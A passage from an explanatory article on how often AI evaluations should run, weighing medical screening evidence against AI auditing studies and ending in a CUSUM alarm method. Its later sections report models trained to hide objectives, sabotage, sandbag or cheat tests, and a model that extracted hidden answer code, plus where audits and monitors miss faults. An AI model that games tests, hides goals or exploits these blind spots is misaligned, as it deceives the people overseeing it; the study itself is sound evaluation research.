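- Nothing adapts to the test. The formulas treat *s* as a fixed property of the test and the fault. It may fall if developers train the model until it passes the suite, or if the model learns to recognise the suite's prompts.

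The formulas also assume that somebody acts on the result. Zhang and Esposito prove in their model that an evaluation has no value if the firm would make the same repairs whatever the result. This can easily happen with a weekly suite if it raises flags faster than engineers can investigate them.

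## What has medicine learned from comparing frequent weak tests with rare strong ones?

Doctors faced the choice between frequent weak tests and rare strong ones long before AI developers did, and in a few cases researchers have compared the two on real patients. The best evidence comes from COVID-19, which is infectious for a week or two, and from cancers of the bowel and cervix, which take years to develop.

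### A virus that grows in days

The two main kinds of test during the pandemic were PCR and rapid tests. PCR, a laboratory method, copies the virus's genetic material until there is enough to detect. It can find about 1,000 copies per millilitre, but results often took one or two days. Rapid tests, often done at home, gave results within minutes but needed about 100,000 copies per millilitre. Larremore and colleagues asked how much this hundredfold difference matters when everyone is tested repeatedly.

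They simulated 10,000 infections. In each, the virus reached 10^3 copies about three days after exposure, climbed over the next few days to a peak between 10^7 and 10^11, and then declined more slowly. People were infectious only above 10^6 copies, and became more infectious as their viral load rose. Without testing, 35% would isolate soon after the peak because of symptoms, and the rest would not isolate. The researchers then tested everyone at intervals from one day to 14 days, isolated those who tested positive, and calculated how much total infectiousness this removed.

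Weekly testing removed 62 to 66% of it and fortnightly testing 45 to 47%, with little difference between the two tests. Testing twice as often helped far more than using a test a hundred times as sensitive to the virus. In a second simulation, of a community of 20,000 people, weekly testing with either test held back the surges in infection, but fortnightly testing did not.

The two tests perform alike because the virus grows so fast. If it grows a millionfold in two days, as is typical in the model, it doubles about every two and a half hours and passes from one detection limit to the other in 16 hours. While the virus is growing, the tests disagree only if someone takes them during those 16 hours, which has about a one in ten chance of happening with weekly testing. Both limits are also below 10^6 copies, so either test can detect an infection before it becomes contagious. PCR's advantage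 lasts longer during recovery, when it can still detect traces of the virus, but isolating people who are no longer infectious prevents almost no transmission. This is the same lag between two detection thresholds discussed earlier, but with a doubling time of hours instead of months.

Waiting for a result does much more damage than lower sensitivity, so a slow laboratory test can easily be worse than a fast, less sensitive one. In one simulated infection, a test on the sixth day removes 65% of the person's total infectiousness if the result is immediate, but only 31% if it takes two days. *Comparative analyses of eighteen rapid antigen tests and RT-PCR for COVID-19 quarantine* (Wells, Pandey and colleagues, 2022) modelled 18 commercial rapid tests separately and found that, in repeated testing, they outperformed PCR with a 24-hour wait.

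These results all come from models. Larremore and colleagues inferred the short gap between the two detection limits partly from influenza and from experiments on ferrets, because nobody had measured it well for this virus in people. Their simulated tests never give a healthy person a positive result, and they nearly always detect the virus once the viral load is above the limit. In one set of runs, 10% of the tests that should have been positive fail because of bad swabs.

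### What repetition achieved in practice

Test Us at Home, an American study, examined how repeated rapid tests perform when ordinary people use them (Soni, Herbert and colleagues, *Performance of Rapid Antigen Tests to Detect Symptomatic and Asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, 2023). It followed 5,353 people who had no symptoms and tested negative at the start. Every 48 hours for about two weeks, they took a rapid test at home and posted another swab to a laboratory for PCR. Of these people, 154 caught the virus, according to the PCR results.

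The researchers then calculated how many of these infections one, two or three rapid tests would have caught if testing began during the first week of infection. The table compares their results with predictions from the formula for independent misses, based on the sensitivity of a single test.

| | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| With symptoms, measured | 82.5% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
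| With symptoms, if misses were independent | | 96.9% | 99.5% |
| Without symptoms, measured | 34.4% | 55.3% | 68.5% |
| Without symptoms, if misses were independent | | 57.0% | 71.8% |

Among people with symptoms, the second test caught roughly 62% of the infections that the first had missed, but the third caught only about 14% of those still left. If the tests had been independent, each would have caught 82.5% of the remaining infections. The 62% and 14% are rough because some of the calculations leave out people with a missing result. Still, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if one test's true sensitivity were 78.3%, the bottom of its confidence interval, three independent tests would catch 99% of infections. The confidence interval for the measured sensitivity of three tests only goes up to 97%.

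Repeated tests probably kept missing some infections. To explain why the tests worked better in people with symptoms, Soni and colleagues suggest that people may differ in how they take the swab, how they read the result and how much material there is to sample. Such differences would also tend to make the test fail repeatedly for the same person.

Among people without symptoms, a single rapid test caught only 9.3% of infections on the day a PCR test first turned positive. Three independent tests with that sensitivity would have caught about 25%, but three real tests over four days caught 56.4%, presumably because the virus was growing. Viral growth makes later tests more sensitive, while shared causes of failure make them less useful than independent ones. Over the whole first week, the two effects seem to have roughly cancelled out, so the totals alone can misleadingly suggest that the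 misses were independent.

The field data also cast doubt on the one-day gap. If rapid tests turned positive only a day after PCR, nearly every infection should have shown up by the second rapid test, two days after the first positive PCR. Among people without symptoms, the first two tests caught only 39.3% of infections. Some of the missed infections may never have reached a high viral load, so those people probably infected few others and missing them did little harm. Twenty participants had a single positive PCR between two negative ones, and the rapid tests caught none of them. Excluding them raises the share of infections that three tests caught in people without symptoms from 68.5% to 79.0%.

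*SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Testing Intervals* (Lau and Aw, 2022) summarises another study, in which researchers tested 43 infected people daily through quarantine. A rapid test at least every third day would have caught almost all of them, and a weekly test would have caught 79.7%. Lau and Aw also report on 161 staff at their own hospital laboratory in Singapore, who took rapid tests twice a week in some periods and three times a week in another. Neither schedule found any infections, and they concluded that two tests a week may suffice. This is weak evidence, because any two schedules look equally good when there are no infections to find.

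### The critics' case

False alarms were the main objection to testing large numbers of healthy people. In *Methodological problems of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care tests*, Hirsch, Bergholz and colleagues (2021) calculated what a million rapid tests a week would produce in Germany if 0.5% of the people tested had the virus. Using one manufacturer's accuracy figures, 36% of the positive results would be correct. Using figures from two universities in Wisconsin, only 11% would be, with 2,060 true positives and 15,920 false ones. Hirsch and colleagues concluded that only people with symptoms should take these tests.

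Their result depends heavily on the false positive rate, which was poorly known for people without symptoms. Manufacturers could certify their own tests, and the critics wanted independent trials. A Cochrane review they cite put the average rate in this group at 1.1%, with a confidence interval from 0.2% to 6.4%, or about 2,000 to 64,000 false alarms per million tests.

Field results also varied widely. Lau and Aw cite a programme in which 903,408 rapid tests produced 1,322 positives. Follow-up PCR tests showed that 462 of these were false, so about two in three were correct. In a university programme, only 35 of 133 positives were correct. The false positive rate was about 0.05% in the first programme and 0.95% in the second, nearly twenty times as high. In Test Us at Home it was about 0.4%. The critics were right that nobody could assume a low rate, but their worst cases were not typical.

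A false positive also does much less harm if a better test follows. In the example with the manufacturer's figures, a PCR test for everyone who tested positive would cut the number of false positives from 8,656 to 121. Most people with a false positive would then only have to take a second test and wait for the result. However, laboratories in Germany checked only 65% of positive rapid tests by PCR, according to Hirsch and colleagues.

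How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what people must do in response to one. Wells and colleagues, some of whom worked for the oil companies BP and BHP, point out that a false positive on an offshore platform can mean evacuating a healthy worker by helicopter. They still considered this less disruptive than an outbreak on the platform caused by a missed case.

### Two cancers that take years

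Bowel cancer usually begins as a polyp, a benign growth. A polyp may take 10 to 15 years to become an invasive tumour, according to *Was ist gesichert in der Vorsorge des kolorektalen Karzinoms?* (Bretthauer, 2025), a review of the evidence on bowel screening. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and can remove any polyps on the spot. The cheap alternative is a stool test that detects traces of blood. *Effective Colorectal Cancer Screening* (Brenner and Hoffmeister, 2026) gives the usual intervals as ten years for colonoscopy and one or two years for the stool test.

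A disease this slow gives a frequent weak test many chances to detect it, but a rare strong test can also catch it in time. Arithmetic alone can't settle which is better, so a direct comparison is valuable. *Effect of invitation to colonoscopy versus faecal immunochemical test screening* (Castells and colleagues, 2025) reports the COLONPREV trial, which randomly assigned 57,404 healthy people in Spain, aged 50 to 69, to be invited for either a single colonoscopy or a stool test every two years. In the colonoscopy group, 31.8% took part in some form of screening, compared with 39.9% in the stool-test group.

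Within ten years, bowel cancer killed 55 people in the colonoscopy group (0.22%) and 60 in the stool test group (0.24%). The trial was designed to show that the stool test was "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a set margin, here 0.16 percentage points. The stool test comfortably met that standard.

The standard was not very demanding, though, because a margin of 0.16 percentage points is more than 70% of the colonoscopy group's risk of dying from the disease. The results are compatible with a death rate in the stool test group anywhere from about a quarter lower to more than half higher than in the colonoscopy group. The trial shows that the choice of invitation makes little difference to the average person's risk over ten years, because that risk is small. It does not show whether one test prevents a much larger share of deaths from the disease than the other.

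Ten years of follow-up may also be too short, because removing a polyp prevents a death that might have come much later. *Effects of Screening Colonoscopy on Colorectal Cancer Mortality* (Brenner, Sergeev and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier trial of sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the bowel. In that trial, the difference in deaths began to appear after nine and a half years and was about four times as large after 12 years as after 10.

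Another large trial, NordICC, compared an invitation to one colonoscopy with no screening. According to Bretthauer, 0.28% of the invited group and 0.31% of the others died of bowel cancer within ten years, which is no clear difference. If ten-year deaths can hardly distinguish colonoscopy from no screening, they are a poor way to compare it with a stool test. AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* reports that the invitation had reduced new cases by 19% after 13 years, but there was still no clear difference in deaths.

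Polyps often don't bleed, so the stool test misses many of them and finds mainly tumours that already exist. Repeating the test does little to help, because a polyp that doesn't bleed this year may well not bleed in two years' time either. Bretthauer concludes that stool tests have only a small effect on how many people get bowel cancer, although they can find it early enough to treat.

In Spain, the cheap stool test served mostly to select people for the expensive colonoscopy, not to replace it. A positive result leads to a colonoscopy, and Bretthauer reports that almost 30% of people in the Spanish trial had at least one positive result over repeated rounds. Brenner and Hoffmeister describe this selection as a way for countries to manage when they lack the doctors and equipment to offer everyone a colonoscopy.

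Cervical screening has moved from a frequent test to a rarer and more sensitive one. For decades, women had a smear test every few years, and a laboratory checked the sample for abnormal cells under a microscope. A single smear misses many early lesions, because the sample may contain few abnormal cells or the person reading it may overlook them. Repeating the test made up for much of this, since most lesions take many years to become cancer.

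Many countries now screen for cervical cancer by testing first for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cases. In December 2017, Australia replaced a smear every two years with an HPV test every five years. The longer interval is safe because the HPV test misses fewer existing lesions and also detects the infection that precedes them. A woman without a lasting infection is unlikely to develop cancer within the next few years, whereas a normal smear shows only that the laboratory found no abnormal cells in that day's sample.

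HPV testing is more sensitive than the smear, but most HPV infections clear up without treatment, so many women who test positive have nothing that needs treating. Programmes often use the smear, the weaker test, as a second step to decide which of them need a closer examination, but it no longer determines how often women are screened.

The change was easier because an HPV test needs only a swab and a laboratory machine, whereas a colonoscopy needs a doctor and an unpleasant day of preparation. When a better test adds little burden, there is less reason to rely on repeating a weak one.

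### How much of this applies to AI

The case for frequent rapid tests depends on two conditions. The amount of virus in a person must rise quickly from the level the strong test can detect to the level the weak test can detect, and both levels must be below the point where people become infectious. A large fault introduced by an AI update meets the first condition, but a dangerous capability that builds up over months does not. The second condition is harder to check for AI. Researchers could grow the virus from samples to see how much of it makes a person infectious, but nobody has an equally direct way to find the level of skill at which a model becomes dangerous.

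The HPV test suggests one way to lengthen the interval between thorough evaluations. If specialists can show that a model lacks something a dangerous capability requires, that result should hold for longer than a finding that the model failed the dangerous task. But this works only if they know what the capability requires and an update can't quickly supply it. An HPV infection usually takes many years to turn into cancer, but AI developers can't count on a similar delay.

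In Spain, the stool test did well partly because more people were willing to take it. A model can't decline a test, so for AI the more relevant comparison would be between people who actually took the tests they were offered. In that comparison, which Bretthauer also reports, 0.02% of the colonoscopy group died of bowel cancer, against 0.11% of the stool test group. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who turn up for a colonoscopy may differ from people who take stool tests, so he warns against relying on it. Still, the result leans towards the strong test, and anyone who cites COLONPREV in favour of cheap AI tests should take it into account.

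Participation can fall when a test is repeated. In Spain, take-up of the stool test fell from more than 30% in the first round to less than 20% over the next four. Automated AI tests run on schedule regardless, but the engineers who read the results may similarly lose interest.

Testing for a virus or a polyp also doesn't make it harder to detect, so a medical test's sensitivity can stay much the same for years. An AI test may lose sensitivity as the model adapts to it, and the screening trials don't measure this effect.

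Medicine also has far more cases to learn from. Castells and colleagues needed more than 50,000 people to compare two tests, and still could not rule out a death rate more than 50% higher in one group than in the other. An AI developer has only a handful of models, many of them closely related. It can run a test thousands of times on each model, but those runs are not independent cases in the way that thousands of patients are.

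Medical researchers can measure a weak test against a better one. Soni and colleagues knew which infections the rapid tests had missed because they had PCR results for the same days. PCR is itself imperfect. Hirsch and colleagues object that it can stay positive for weeks after an infection and doesn't show whether a person is contagious. In the Wisconsin study, laboratories grew the virus from only 34 of 73 samples that were positive on both tests. AI developers can use a thorough evaluation as the standard for a weak test, but if both tests miss a model's fault, they will count that model as healthy. To count those misses too, they need models with planted faults.

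## How much do AI evaluations miss, and does repeating them help?

In an auditing game, researchers give testers a model with a planted fault and don't tell them what the fault is. The share of planted faults the testers find is an estimate of their sensitivity.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a form of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the score's designers wanted) and then to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. Three successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The same teams can't repeat the test to narrow that range because they now know the answer, and there are few other experts to recruit.

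AI agents don't have this problem, because a new copy of an agent has no memory of earlier games. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, presented three auditing agents in July 2025 in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. One is an investigator that chats with the suspect model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activations. In the game Marks and colleagues designed, it found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Single runs tended to stick with an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings in an outer loop, which raised the success rate to 42%.

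If the misses had been independent, and one successful run had been enough, four runs would have succeeded 43% of the time. Anthropic's many runs therefore did about as well as four independent ones. Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes with the same title as Anthropic's post, says the combining agent starts from ten reports. Ten independent runs would have succeeded 75% of the time.

Correlated misses may not explain the whole gap, because the combining agent may also fail to recognise the right answer among the reports and discard it. Both percentages could also be too high for other models, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent.

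Anthropic's second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so another run would probably fail on the same ones. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a human to read.

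### Easy faults and hard faults

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of test models, 56 in all, from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as withholding information from users who might harm animals, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. The researchers trained each behaviour into the models using either conversations that displayed it or fictional documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to it, which makes four versions of each behaviour.

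An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each of the 56 models through ordinary chat, then listed ten suspected behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Over 16 runs per model, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time, a low rate given that it had ten guesses per run.

Individual results differed greatly from the average sensitivity of 35.5%. The agent found the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 17 of 64, and one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16. Ten independent runs would find 99% of faults if every fault had the average sensitivity, but they would find a fault with a sensitivity of 1 in 16 only 48% of the time.

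Some misses happen because the agent never triggers the behaviour. For example, the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers appears only when the user seems to work at Anthropic. In other cases the agent sees the evidence and misreads it. One of the 14 behaviours is a tone that grows more excited as a conversation goes on, and agents that had read summaries describing this mistook it for flattery. More runs give an agent more chances to trigger a behaviour, but they don't make it better at interpreting what it sees.

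### The mathematics of correlated misses

The formula for repeated tests, 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*, gives a single sensitivity *s* to every fault. Suppose instead that the sensitivity *S* varies from fault to fault, with *s* as its average. For any one fault, *n* runs all miss with probability (1 − *S*)^*n*, so the share of faults that *n* runs find is

1 − E[(1 − *S*)^*n*],

where E stands for the average over all faults. This is never higher than the simple formula gives, and it is lower whenever *S* varies and there is more than one run. Faults with below-average sensitivity add more to the misses than faults with above-average sensitivity take away. For two runs, the cost is exactly the variance of *S*:

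E[(1 − *S*)²] = (1 − *s*)² + Var(*S*).

A hypothetical suite catches half of all faults with probability 0.4 each per run and never catches the other half. Its average sensitivity is 0.2, the same as the weekly suite's in the earlier example. A second suite can catch every fault. It catches a fifth of them with probability 0.6 each per run and the rest with probability 0.1 each, so its average sensitivity is also 0.2. The table shows the share of faults that each suite would find.

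| Runs | Every fault at 0.2 | Half at 0.4, half never | A fifth at 0.6, the rest at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 47% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% | 72% |
| 26 | over 99% | 50% | 95% |

Ten runs of the suite with blind spots find 50% of faults, compared with the 89% expected if runs were independent, and further runs add almost nothing. The last two columns agree for one and two runs because both suites have the same average and variance. A developer who ran a suite only twice on each planted fault could not tell whether it would eventually find nearly all faults or never more than half. Telling the two kinds of suite apart requires many runs on each fault, so Sheshadri and colleagues had good reason to use 16.

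Blind spots also limit how reassuring a clean record can be. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that an update introduced a fault. Ignoring false alarms, ten clean runs reduce that to 1.2% if each run has a 20% chance of catching any given fault. If half of all faults are in a blind spot, ten clean runs reduce it only to 5.3%, and a hundred would leave it about the same.

Blind spots also change the earlier comparison with the half-yearly specialists. With a harm window of 30 days, the weekly suite's chance of finding a fault in time falls from 61% to 44%, still well above the specialists' 16%. But over half a year, the suite finds 50% of faults and the specialists find 95%. The specialists now match the suite at a harm window of about 96 days, whereas a suite without blind spots would stay ahead for most of the half-year.

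The team may not notice this from its own records. The suite takes an average of 14 days to catch the faults it does catch, compared with 31.5 days if every fault had a sensitivity of 0.2. It looks faster because the average excludes the hardest faults, which the suite never catches.

The classic evidence against assuming independence comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the result most versions agreed on. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence task, which students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. They ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. If the failures had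 been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, largely because some inputs were difficult for many of the programmers.

A second test suite bought from another supplier may miss some of the same problems as the first. The two suites share no code, but their writers have probably read the same papers and worried about the same dangers. Using one AI model in several roles could have the same effect. When the AuditBench agent had help with its prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the investigator and the prompt writer.

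### Behaviours that rarely show

Repetition is most useful for a fault that appears at random, but even then a clean result only puts an upper limit on how common the fault can be. If the fault occurs in a fraction *p* of answers, *n* independent answers are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

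One clean run of the 500-prompt suite therefore shows only that the model threatens its user in fewer than about one in 167 answers (0.6%). Twenty-six clean runs lower the limit to about one in 4,300. At that rate, a product that gives a million answers a day could still make about 230 threats a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the team would need three million clean answers and a scoring program that almost never misses a threat.

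The rule assumes independent samples of the kind of use that matters, and repeated runs of the same suite may not provide them. Suppose one prompt in 5,000 makes the model threaten its user every time, and all other prompts are safe. The suite's 500 prompts have a 9.5% chance of including at least one that triggers a threat. Running the same prompts every week for half a year leaves that chance at 9.5%, while using 500 new prompts each week raises it to 93%. Both schedules produce 13,000 answers, and the rate of threats among users is the same in both cases.

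Most behaviours probably fall between these extremes, with some prompts much more likely than others to set them off. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this variation to predict failures that a small test would not show. It estimated an "elicitation probability" for each prompt, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 100,000 attempts looks safe in a pass-or-fail test, but its elicitation probability still gives information about how the model might respond to worse prompts.

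Jones and colleagues found that as the number of prompts grows, the worst prompt becomes more likely to elicit a failure, and that this increase is fairly regular. If *p* is the probability that the worst of *n* prompts elicits a failure, then −log *p* shrinks roughly as a power of *n*. Suppose *p* is 10^−8 for the worst of 100 prompts and 10^−4 for the worst of 1,000, so that −log *p* halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold. A test of those 1,000 prompts would almost certainly find no failures. But if the halving continues, *p* will be 1 in 100 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 10 for the worst of 100,000.

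A probability of 10^−8 is too small to measure by counting answers, so for most of their experiments the researchers chose one specific harmful answer to each question and calculated its probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. They then plotted −log(−log *p*) against log *n* for the ten riskiest prompts, fitted a straight line, and extended it.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than just the riskiest. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because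 they make a model look safer than it is.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the forecast depends on ten prompts that another sample might not have included. It also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' prompts, so it doesn't cover kinds of requests that the suite lacks. Still, a weekly suite that recorded 500 probabilities would give more warning than one that recorded 500 passes, and it would take little extra work where the model's provider reveals those probabilities.

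### Varied prompts or more runs?

If repeated runs share a weakness, changing the test should help more than running it again, and AuditBench provides some evidence for this. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent extra tools for questioning the models. Prefilling lets the agent write the opening words of the model's answer. Another tool has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and a third has it continue raw text outside any conversation. With these tools alone, the agent did no better than with ordinary chat, at 34.5 to 35.0%. The agent often ignored the tools or used them unimaginatively.

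The researchers then had another model write 20 or 100 different scenarios for each tool, run all of them and return the results to the agent. With these varied prompts, success rose to 51.6% for prefilling, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for raw text.

The effect on particular faults was much larger. Ordinary chat had exposed one of the models sceptical of AI regulation in 1 run of 16. With varied prefilling or varied raw text, the agent exposed it in 15 of 16. If the runs were independent and the rate of 1 in 16 were exact, it would take about 43 ordinary runs to match a single run with the varied prompts. That rate comes from one success, so it could easily be several times higher or lower, but the varied prompts are almost certainly better at exposing this model. When asked to write user messages, the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at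 Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

A second test can be worth adding even if it is weaker overall. Petri, an open-source agent that turns short instructions into long test conversations, produced 50 summaries per model for the AuditBench agent to read. The AuditBench agent's success rate was 30.9% with the summaries and 35.5% without them. But with the summaries, it found the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, while it found the concern for animals in 37 runs, down from 60.

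Assuming the runs are independent, two ordinary runs would find a fault 73% of the time on average for these two behaviours, while one ordinary run and one run with the summaries would find it 85% of the time. The two kinds of run have nearly the same average sensitivity (60% and 61%), so the difference comes from their different weak points. Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviours because they showed the contrast, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

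Varied prompts helped mostly with models whose faults the researchers had planted with fictional documents. Varied raw text exposed more than 80% of those faults, perhaps because the models had learned them from raw text. Among models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent worse. More runs, or more varied prompts of the kinds tried so far, would not make the agent a sensitive test for faults like these.

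### Thorough evaluations also miss faults

The hypothetical specialists have a sensitivity of 95%, but nobody has measured a figure like that for a real thorough evaluation. The closest test is a game at Anthropic, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, in which Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tried a shortened version of the audit that the company performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has the same role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

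Without Bowman, the automated part of the audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage correctly, but the averages and the overall summary obscured this evidence because all five models misbehaved in small ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. In this case, the thorough evaluation added a better interpretation of results the cheap one had already produced.

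Three attempts with no misses are too few to show that the miss rate is low. The rule of three is too rough for so few attempts, but an exact calculation gives a 95% upper limit of 63%. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing. Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran a game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, questioning those models and reading their answers was not enough to identify them.

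Real evaluators often have less time than the four weeks in the example. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators usually get days, not weeks. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can hardly design tests for the particular model or check whether a failure came from the model or from a bug in their own setup.

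Evaluators also miss things when their access to the model is limited. Many outside evaluators can only send prompts and read the answers. If the model's safety filters are on, a refusal can look like an inability. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators access to the model's written reasoning and to versions that don't refuse, which can help distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that won't. For the most consequential assessments, they also favour letting evaluators retrain the model or inspect its internal activations. Without such access, evaluators may fail to draw out the model's full ability, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. A second team working under the same restrictions will probably miss much the same things.

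A well-equipped evaluator can still fail to get a usable answer. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version with fewer restrictions. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

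METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, but this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. If time horizons double every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

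A company with a 40-hour limit would pass the model under one scoring rule and stop it under the other two. Repeating the tasks would narrow the intervals, but it wouldn't show which rule was right. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on benchmark results that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not dangerously far ahead of others. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

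If the specialists find only 70% of faults, a weekly suite that flags everything they flag has a sensitivity of about 70%. A developer who measures the suite against the specialists' findings will record its sensitivity as 100%.

### What planted faults cannot show

Planted faults avoid this problem, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and it isn't clear which is more common. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly legible part of its internals, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. In that respect, planted faults are probably too easy to find. But the researchers trained all 56 models not to confess, while many natural faults aren't hidden; GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, cheated quite openly.

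Researchers can plant only the faults they have thought of, and they can usually write tests for those. A set of planted faults is therefore likely to include too few of the blind spots that matter most, and a test suite that finds every planted fault may still miss an unfamiliar kind.

Even comparisons between tests may not hold for other models. The AuditBench agent exposed 51.3% of the models in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, averaged over all tools. The two groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in their training. Interpretability tools helped the agent with the easiest group but made it perform worse on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like the next real model, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing every auditing tool on several kinds of planted fault.

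Researchers can instead study failures that have already become public. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) classified 36 verifiable incidents with AI systems and judged that in 53% of them neither monitoring nor evaluation had given any sign of trouble. She distinguishes blind spots that a developer could remove by adding a known check from those that no available signal would reveal, and most of the deployment incidents she examined were of the first kind. The 53% is not a miss rate for AI tests, because failures that a test catches early seldom reach a court or a newspaper, and one of her six categories counts as undetected by definition.

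AuditBench had an unintended fault of its own. When Sheshadri and colleagues checked 11,060 transcripts from their first round of experiments, they found that some models continued past the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models trained with one of the two methods for discouraging confession. The cause was an error in about 11% of the training examples for that method. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all their experiments.

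## How can weak results be added up without constant false alarms?

Running a test more often gives it more chances to catch a fault, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the Monday suite flags a healthy model in 2% of its runs, twice the rate assumed at the start. Over a year without faults, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98^52 ≈ 65%.

A team with 20 such suites, each testing for a different problem, would get a false alarm every two and a half weeks on average.

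As in medical screening, most flags can be false when faults are rare. Suppose an update introduces a fault once every two years, and the team removes it as soon as the suite flags it. Over two years, the suite then raises one real flag and about two false ones. If the fault appears only once in twenty years, about one flag in 22 is real, and engineers who have already investigated 21 false alarms may well dismiss it.

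One simple remedy is to raise an alarm only after two flags in a row. On a healthy model this happens about once in 2,550 runs, or 49 years of weekly runs, if false alarms are independent. But if the suite flags a fault in 20% of its runs, it needs 30 runs on average to produce two flags in a row, compared with five for a single flag. The rule also ignores flags that aren't consecutive, so flags in weeks 1, 3 and 5 wouldn't trigger an alarm, even though they would be very unlikely on a healthy model.

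### Keeping a running score

The statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*. It gives every result a score, adds up the scores, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

The score measures how strongly a result points to a fault. It is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result with a fault divided by its probability without one. A flag has a probability of 20% with the fault and 2% without it, so its score is ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30. A pass scores ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.20. One flag therefore outweighs about eleven passes, and in round numbers the procedure is:

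1. Start at zero.
2. After each run, add 11 points for a flag or subtract 1 for a pass.
3. If the sum falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold, for example 23 points.

Suppose the suite raises a flag in week 2, bringing the sum to 11. Six passes lower it to 5, and a second flag in week 9 raises it to 16. Three more passes lower it to 13, and a third flag in week 13 raises it to 24, which triggers an alarm even though no two flags came in a row. If the first flag had been a false alarm, eleven passes would have returned the sum to zero.

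The reset in step 3 stops old passes from hiding a new fault. Without it, the sum would fall to about −79 points after two healthy years, and a new fault would take more than a year just to bring it back to zero.

The table compares the rules, using exact calculations for the rounded scores and a sum that starts at zero when the fault appears.

| Rule | Mean runs between false alarms | Mean runs to detect the fault |
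|---|---|---|
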